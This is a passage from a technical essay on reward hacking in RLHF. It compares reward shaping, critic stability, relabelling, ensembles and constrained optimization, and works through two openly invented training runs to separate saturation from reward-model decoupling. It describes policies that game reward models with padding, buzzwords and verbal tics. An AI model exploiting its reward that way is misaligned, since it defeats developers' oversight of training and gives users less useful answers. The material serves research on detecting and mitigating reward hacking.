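Another result suggests decoupling. PAR's reward is a predicted probability of winning, so we can check it against the judge's choices. Fu and colleagues found that the prediction tracked the win rate up to about 0.8 (a lead of 1.4 points over the reference) and became less reliable above that. Saturation would not cause this, because a response that is only trivially better should still win. Judge errors could explain part of it.

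Most of the evidence fits the idea that shaping limits optimization pressure on a reward that decouples at high scores. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, much as a ceiling did. Min-max scaling acts like a heavier KL penalty. If scores are normally distributed, 10,000 of them span about 7.7 standard deviations, so the effective penalty is nearly eight times as heavy under min-max scaling as under standardization. This may be why min-max scaling succeeded and standardization failed. Lower pressure would also delay the decline without raising the peak by much, as Fu and colleagues observed.

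The formal KL limit explains little of this. Fu and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.005, which gives a limit of 200 nats, whereas best-of-n with 60,000 samples moves only about 10 nats from the reference policy.

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested limits on the reward without training a policy or a critic. Their decoding method adds a multiple of the reward model's score to each candidate token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. When the multiple was large and the reward was uncapped, GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as the unmodified model's less than 40% of the time. Capping the per-token reward at 5 or 2 gave better results, and with the cap at 2 there was no reward hacking at any multiple they tried, so reducing optimization pressure can help even without any effect on training.

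A cap also hides real differences between good responses. In another of their tests, with a different decoding method, capping reduced the average score from 3.10 to 2.96, barely above the unmodified model's 2.95. Their sigmoid with a threshold chosen for each prompt reached 3.37.

### The role of the critic

Fu and colleagues favour another explanation, that bounded rewards are easier for the critic to predict. Large rewards produce large prediction errors, which lead to erratic policy updates. The critic's loss was much steadier under PAR. The collapses also look like instability, since a policy that is only exploiting its reward model should not lose proxy reward.

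Their theorem adds little support because its bound is so loose. It shows that the variance of the total reward the critic must predict is at most 1/(1 − d)², where d is the discount factor. The discount factor makes later rewards count slightly less, and with their setting of 0.999, the limit is 1,000,000. The simpler fact that a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25 is more informative.

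The smaller effect under GRPO fits this explanation but does not prove it. GRPO's standardization already removes differences in overall reward scale, so shaping has less to change. Fu and colleagues also adjusted learning rates and training lengths for each algorithm. A cleaner test would keep PPO and divide both the raw reward and the KL weight by the same constant, which would give the critic smaller numbers without changing the optimal policy. If this worked as well as PAR, a steadier critic would be the likely reason.

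Reward shaping can matter without a critic because it changes how a response compares with the others in its group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful response scored 8, while a long one full of buzzwords scored 20 and raised the average of the four responses to 9. After GRPO's standardization, the useful response had an advantage of −0.15 and the long one had +1.66.

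Suppose the other two responses scored 5.5 and 2.5, which fits those figures, and the reference score was 5. The sigmoid then gives the useful response a reward of 0.95, the long one 1.00, and the other two 0.62 and 0.08. The useful response's advantage rises to +0.79, and the long one's falls to +0.91. Training would now reinforce the useful response instead of suppressing it, although the long one still ranks first.

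Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why this change of sign matters. An update, taking each response by itself, makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. They suggest that reward hacking often begins when errors in the reward model reverse these signs. Their method gives less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model's final layer. It trains without a critic. In most of their tests, it had the highest win rate as judged by a gold reward model.

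Critic-free training can also fail badly without shaping. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on clinical counselling and creative writing with a variant of GRPO. The reward model's score kept rising, but scores on the counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 and on the writing benchmark from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

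The remedy was to subtract 0.5 from the reward for each undesirable habit in a response. Every five steps, one language model looked for new habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and another checked every response for the habits on the current list. This raised the peaks to 3.92 and 62.1, and the final scores to 3.80 and 60.5.

Unlike a sigmoid, such penalties can move a bad response below a good one. The higher peaks also show that value had not saturated when the original runs peaked, because the policy could still produce better answers and the benchmarks could detect them. Baldo and colleagues did not compare their penalties with PAR, so we can't tell how much of the improvement PAR would have achieved.

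### Shaping as a diagnostic

A developer who tries shaping on a run that has gone flat needs to judge the result by something other than the shaped reward, because a sigmoid levels off whatever happens to true value. If the average response moves from 3 to 6 points above the reference, PAR's reward rises by only 0.045. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping training at this plateau. That may be sensible in practice, but the plateau isn't evidence that true value has saturated.

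The developer also cannot compare training rewards across reward shapes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives an example from a task with checkable answers. A run whose reward gave partial credit, plus a small amount for correct formatting, reached a training reward of 0.358, while a run rewarded only for exact answers reached 0.216. Yet the first run's best rate of exact answers was 20.5%, slightly below the second's 21.6%.

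A better comparison plots true value against the raw score for both the shaped and raw runs. If the shaped run follows the raw run's curve but stops earlier, shaping has only reduced the amount of optimization, and an earlier checkpoint of the raw run would have worked as well. If the shaped run lies above that curve, shaping has either changed which responses improved or avoided damage from unstable training, and the developer would still need to find out which of the two happened.

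Even when shaping clearly succeeds, the result may not distinguish saturation from decoupling. Suppose the raw run ends 6 points above the reference and the shaped run ends 3 points above it. If value saturates, true value might be 1 − e^(−x), where x is the number of points above the reference, so it is 0.95 at 3 points and almost 1 at 6. If the signal decouples, true value might rise in a straight line to 1 at 3 points, with any further reward coming from harmless padding. Shaping avoids much pointless optimization in both cases and loses almost no true value. But in the second case, further real improvements would still be valuable, and only a better reward model would lead the policy to them.

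A failed run also has more than one possible explanation. The developer may have set the reference score too high or too low, or the reward model may make harmful errors at ordinary scores, where the sigmoid is steep. Zhou and colleagues created errors of this kind by giving some below-average responses the highest reward in their group and some above-average ones the lowest. With 10% of rewards corrupted, the final proxy reward was 0.0814 with PAR and 0.0808 without it.

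If true value falls while the shaped reward is still rising, the reward must have decoupled from true value or omitted something important, and the problem began before the shaping function leveled off. If true value also fell under the raw reward, that run alone was enough to rule out saturation as the whole explanation.

A remedy that works for both saturation and decoupling does little to tell them apart. As an invented example, suppose the two faults are equally likely, and that shaping matches the raw run's best result, without a later decline, in 90% of saturated runs and 80% of decoupled ones. If shaping succeeds, the probability of saturation rises from 50% to only 53%. If it fails, the probability of decoupling rises to 67%, or less if the developer may have chosen the reference score badly.

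## A worked diagnosis and the choice of remedy

Two hypothetical training runs, with invented numbers, show how the tests fit together. In both runs, the proxy reward of the median response rises from 3.0 to 5.0 while its true value barely changes. True value here means how many dollars a well-informed user would pay for the response.

Run A trains an assistant on household questions, such as how long to boil an egg. All of its reward comes from quality, so S = q. Value in dollars is V = 1 − e^(−q), so no answer is worth more than $1. Run B trains an assistant on money questions, such as which of two loans is cheaper. Value equals q, with no ceiling, and a good adviser's answer would be worth about $3. The policy never gets close to $3 because almost all of the reward it gains comes from the irrelevant part, h.

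| Proxy reward | Run A: value | Run B: value (equal to q) | Run B: h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.05 |
| 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2.53 |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 3.51 |
| 5.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.01 |

The two value curves match to two decimals at every point. In the earlier product v′(q) × s, the slope v′(q) averages about 0.02 in run A, and the share s of the reward that comes through quality is 1. In run B, the slope is 1 and the share is 0.02.

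### Ruling out the other causes

The reward has gained two points in both runs, so neither optimizer has stalled. Few responses reach the token limit. The developer trains a reward model on 3,000 comparisons instead of 300,000, and the plateau stays where it was in both runs, so the amount of preference data does not seem to be causing it.

The measure of value may have reached the top of its range, so the developer compares answers from the end of the plateau with answers from its beginning. For each of 400 prompts, judges see one answer from each point, with scores two points apart. If the judges choose by quality alone and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they prefer the later answer 88% of the time in run A and 51% in run B.

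The judges choose run A's later answer 88% of the time, which could mean that the run is still making worthwhile progress, so they are also asked how much they would pay for each answer. They would pay about 4 cents more for the later one. The same judges have priced answers to other questions at $3, so a $1 cap on their prices does not explain the small difference. Judges fooled by the padding in run B would also have chosen the later answer 88% of the time, so their accuracy needs checking too. On loan questions with known answers, they make no more mistakes with the late responses than with the early ones.

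### Headroom, agreement and the text

The developer now draws 16 responses per prompt from each final policy. Within a prompt, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.71 in both runs. In run A, all of this variation comes from quality. In run B, the standard deviation is 0.1 for q and 0.7 for h.

The reward model's pick scores about 1.25 points above the average response. In run A, that pick is the best of the 16, so the headroom is zero. In run B, only a fiftieth of the 1.25 points reflects quality, so the pick is worth about $1.02. The best response in the pool is worth $1.17, so the headroom is 15 cents.

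Real panels would measure somewhat less. If the first panel's averaged ratings have errors of 10 cents, as large as the spread in value, its picks in run B are worth only 10 cents more than the reward model's. In run A the panel can hardly tell the responses apart, and its picks are worth about a cent less than the reward model's. The developer also adds an expert's answer to each pool. The second panel values these answers at $1.00 in run A and $3.00 in run B, so the second assistant could improve far more than its own responses suggest.

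Judges next compare pairs of responses to the same prompt whose scores differ by one point. Among low-scoring responses from early in training, they choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time in run A and 70% in run B. Among the highest-scoring responses, they choose it 73% of the time in run A and about 50% in run B. At high scores, run A's reward model therefore predicts preferences as well as it did early in training, while run B's does about as well as chance.

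To find out whether the score from run B's reward model still responds to quality at all, the developer has to hold h fixed. Editing responses works better here than matching natural pairs on length and layout, because two matched responses typically differ in quality by about 0.1, and judges would pick the better one in only 52.5% of comparisons. An expert adds the missing loan calculation and cuts an equal amount of filler, keeping length and layout the same. The score rises by 2 points, and judges prefer the edited version 88% of the time. An editor then removes the padding from an unedited response but keeps all the information. The score falls by 2 points, and judges split evenly.

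So the reward model in run B still scores better answers higher, but it also rewards other things that it shouldn't. The preference rate was 88% in both runs, but the gain that came with it was 4 cents in run A and $2 in run B.

The last step is to read the responses. Late answers about eggs add an adjustment for altitude and a way to test an egg without cracking it. Late answers about loans restate both offers, put them in a table and end by advising the user to read the terms carefully. The average loan answer has grown from 150 to 320 words, but the share that works out the total cost of each loan is still 12%. Guessing the diagnosis from the responses alone would have been possible but risky, because answers grew longer in both runs and only the judgments show which additions people wanted.

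### How many judgments a comparison needs

If n independent judgments split near 50%, the measured share has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. Suppose the true share is 50% plus a margin δ. To have a 90% chance of detecting the margin at the usual 5% significance level, δ must be 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors, which gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)²/(4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ².

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends this formula for planning human evaluations. It gives the following numbers:

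| True share preferring the better model | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 26,300 |
| 55% | 1,050 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 73% | 50 |
| 88% | 18 |

For run B, the diagnosis only requires ruling out a large lead. Confirming the 51% would take 26,300 judgments, which would cost too much. With 204 of 400 judgments favouring the later answer, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 56%. In run A, 352 of 400 gives an interval from 85% to 91%.

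These intervals also put limits on s. In log-odds, the upper end of run B's interval, 56%, corresponds to a quality difference of 0.24 points, so at most about 12% of run B's two-point gain came through quality. The lower end of run A's interval corresponds to 1.7 points, so at least 86% of run A's gain came through quality. The calculation depends on the assumption that judges respond to q and ignore h.

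Headroom is an average difference in price, so it needs a different formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example of detecting a difference of 0.03 with 80% probability. If the price differences in the headroom test have a standard deviation of 20 cents, detecting an average of 3 cents with the same probability would take about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2²/0.03², or 350 prompts.

Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin. In one of the paper's examples, a pilot of 50 gives a share of 56%, which implies that 731 judgments are needed. But the confidence interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 70%, so the number needed could be 66 or many thousands. It seems safer to plan around the smallest margin that would change the decision.

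The formula also leaves out ties, which can be numerous. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) compared two training methods on 817 prompts, using a language model as the judge. One method won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. Its reported win rate, which excludes ties, is 54.6%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 50% to 59%, so the advantage may be close to nothing.

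An inconclusive comparison often means there were too few judgments, as Lee stresses. Misreading such a result is a particular danger here, because a developer who finds no significant preference may conclude that value has saturated.

### Remedies for run A

The simplest remedy is to stop training. Training past a reward of 4.0 added about a cent per answer, and further training could add at most another 0.7 cents.

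Harder prompts may still be worth training on. The table describes the median response, and the assistant can answer some questions badly even when the median is saturated. The developer should sort the prompts by the value of the current answers, check that the reward model's scores also agree with judges on the lowest-ranked prompts, and then continue training on those.

Developers who train on several rewards can shift effort to another objective. *SAW* (2026) observes that models master objectives at different rates. The scores for an objective learned early become nearly uniform, and the remaining differences behave like noise. Its method adjusts the weights during training to favour objectives whose scores still vary. This would not help in run A, where the value has levelled off but the reward has not, and the scores vary as much as in run B. The developer would have to lower the weight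 by hand or use a reward that levels off.

Shifting effort also fails when objectives conflict. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) found that shortening the responses of two 8-billion-parameter models consistently made them less accurate. Changing the reward weights during training brought little gain. The paper suggests that the models had either saturated during pretraining or lacked the capacity to learn both objectives.

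### New preferences for run B

Run B needs comparisons between the policy's current responses, made by judges who will not reward padding. Gao and colleagues estimated what repeated relabelling could achieve. Their equation for reinforcement learning gives a gold reward of d(α − β log d) at distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the developer covers the same distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

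R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Relabelling therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. With the earlier illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round peaks at d = 2.72 with a gold reward of 1.36. Covering that distance in two rounds would add 0.94, and four rounds would add 1.88.

The estimate assumes that distances add up from round to round and that α and β stay constant. With constant coefficients, each round has as much to gain as the first, so the formula cannot represent saturation and would predict impossible improvements for run A. Relabelling also does not reduce the losses from ordinary noise, which α reflects.

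Gao and colleagues add that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds. The earlier limit for a perfect, normally distributed reward, σ√(2K), gives an estimate of that number. With σ = 1 and d = 2.72, the limit is 3.84, which the formula exceeds at seven rounds.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment that the estimate requires. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, and in each round a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank from round to round. Most variants gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

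The log k formula predicts slowing gains, since going from one round to two adds more than twice as much as going from three to four. But Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the original supervised policy at the start of each round, so the distances did not accumulate as the formula assumes. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. With one such method, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new weights worked better, but it could not fix the worst runs.

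Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far also worked better than training it on only the latest batch or on a sample of fixed size. Averaging the successive reward models did not match this when the models had 70 million parameters, but it came close with 160 million. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, which helps explain the advantage of pooling. For run B, then, the developer should add the new comparisons to the old ones and restart from the reference policy instead of continuing from the padded one.

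Relabelling can also backfire. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the policy generates the data for its next reward model, so if most of its responses exploit an error, retraining on them can reinforce that error. They call this alignment collapse. In their small simulations, it happened mainly when the reward model was too simple to represent true value. Their reward model also learned from only the 50 most recent samples, whereas Wolf and colleagues kept all samples, which may be one reason the two studies give such different impressions of iteration.

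The proposed correction lowers the scores of responses that the reward model seems to overrate. One version queries a source of true preferences directly. A second version, which needs fewer resources, uses the change in scores after the latest retraining, because a drop suggests that the old score was too high. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the first version won 63% of decisive comparisons with standard iteration. The second had the 54.6% win rate discussed above.

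### More cautious scoring

If new labels have to wait, the developer can make the existing reward harder to exploit. One option is to score each response with an ensemble of reward models and use the lowest score. With this method, Coste and colleagues needed a KL weight of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimization in reinforcement learning. With a single reward model they needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. But five models trained on the same comparisons in run B would probably all reward tables and closing advice.

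*From Curiosity to Caution* applies a different kind of pessimism to best-of-n. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's error tends to be larger on unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of that error from each response's score before picking the highest. Suppose an unusual response scores 5.0 with an error of 2.0, and a typical one scores 4.4 with an error of 0.5. With a multiplier of 0.5, the adjusted scores are 4.0 and 4.15, so the method picks the typical response.

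The tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 responses per question. The percentages are for correct answers:

| Selection method | School mathematics: best | School mathematics: at n = 512 | BigBench-Hard: best | BigBench-Hard: at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

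On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, selection worked best without the reward. A penalty can limit the damage from a reward model in that state, but it still needs to be replaced.

In run B, the developer should train the network on responses from the reference policy. By the end of training, padding is typical of the current policy, so a network trained on that policy's output would not flag it as unusual. Even with the reference responses, the penalty may reject an unusually good answer, such as one of the few that calculate the cost of each loan. *From Curiosity to Caution* similarly criticizes an earlier method for passing over good but slightly unusual answers because it keeps the whole distribution of selected responses close to the original.

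The last option is to stop at the peak. Run B has no clear peak yet, because its padding is harmless so far. Optimizing harder to find one can take a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Going back to the checkpoint at a reward of 3.5 would remove much of the padding and reduce the value of each answer by 2 cents, but it would bring the assistant no closer to the $3 answers.

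### Capping the reward without a diagnosis

A developer can also limit the reward without finding out why it stopped helping. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this with two rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how much the model's reply overlapped in wording with a person's reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other text metrics as a proxy for true value.

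They call the level of a reward at which true value peaks that reward's proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of thresholds differed from the peaks they found by optimizing each reward alone, and this pair worked better. Training then kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each reward at its threshold. Each reward's weight is a Lagrange multiplier learned during training. It rises while the reward is below its threshold and falls once the reward is above it, becoming negative if necessary.

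This gave better results than ordinary training with fixed weights. Setting the thresholds 10% too low made performance level off sooner, and setting them 10% too high led to overoptimization. The method therefore needs some access to true value. Moskovitz and colleagues obtained it either through repeated runs or by adjusting the thresholds within a single longer run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single learned reward model, locating the peak several times using a gold model and keeping the most conservative result.

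Value never falls in the constructed runs, so strictly speaking neither run has a proxy point. If the developer instead caps the reward at about 4.0, where value comes within 2 cents of its highest level, both assistants end up with answers worth 98 cents. This is a good outcome for run A, especially if the cap frees effort for another objective. In run B the cap prevents some padding, but the developer may never learn that answers worth $3 were possible.

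### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a round of relabelling takes 5,000 comparisons at $2 each, or $10,000. If the developer mistakes run A for a decoupled run, the new reward model can add at most 0.7 cents of value per answer, and the labels would pay for themselves only after about 1.5 million answers. The mistake wastes money but does little harm to users.

Mistaking run B for a saturated one costs more if the assistant is widely used. If relabelling captured a tenth of the $2 difference between the current answers and the expert ones, it would pay for itself after 50,000 answers. The loss grows if the developer responds to the supposed saturation with harder prompts but keeps the same reward model, because further training will mostly add padding and may eventually add something harmful. The recovery problems Wolf and colleagues observed are a reason to keep the earlier checkpoints.

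For an assistant that will give 500,000 answers, relabelling is worth $100,000 if the reward has decoupled and at most about $3,400 if value has saturated, so the developer should relabel whenever the probability of decoupling is above about 7%. For an assistant that will give only 40,000 answers, relabelling would be worth $8,000 even if decoupling were certain, which is less than it costs.

At the same rate, the 400 comparisons between early and late answers cost $800, and they are enough to tell the two runs apart. The full headroom test takes at least 19,200 ratings. Even at 50 cents each, these would cost at least $9,600, nearly as much as the relabelling, so the test makes sense only when the cheaper comparison is inconclusive. If the diagnosis is decoupling, the developer can add the 400 comparisons to the new training data, but will then need fresh ones to check whether the new reward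 model has solved the problem.
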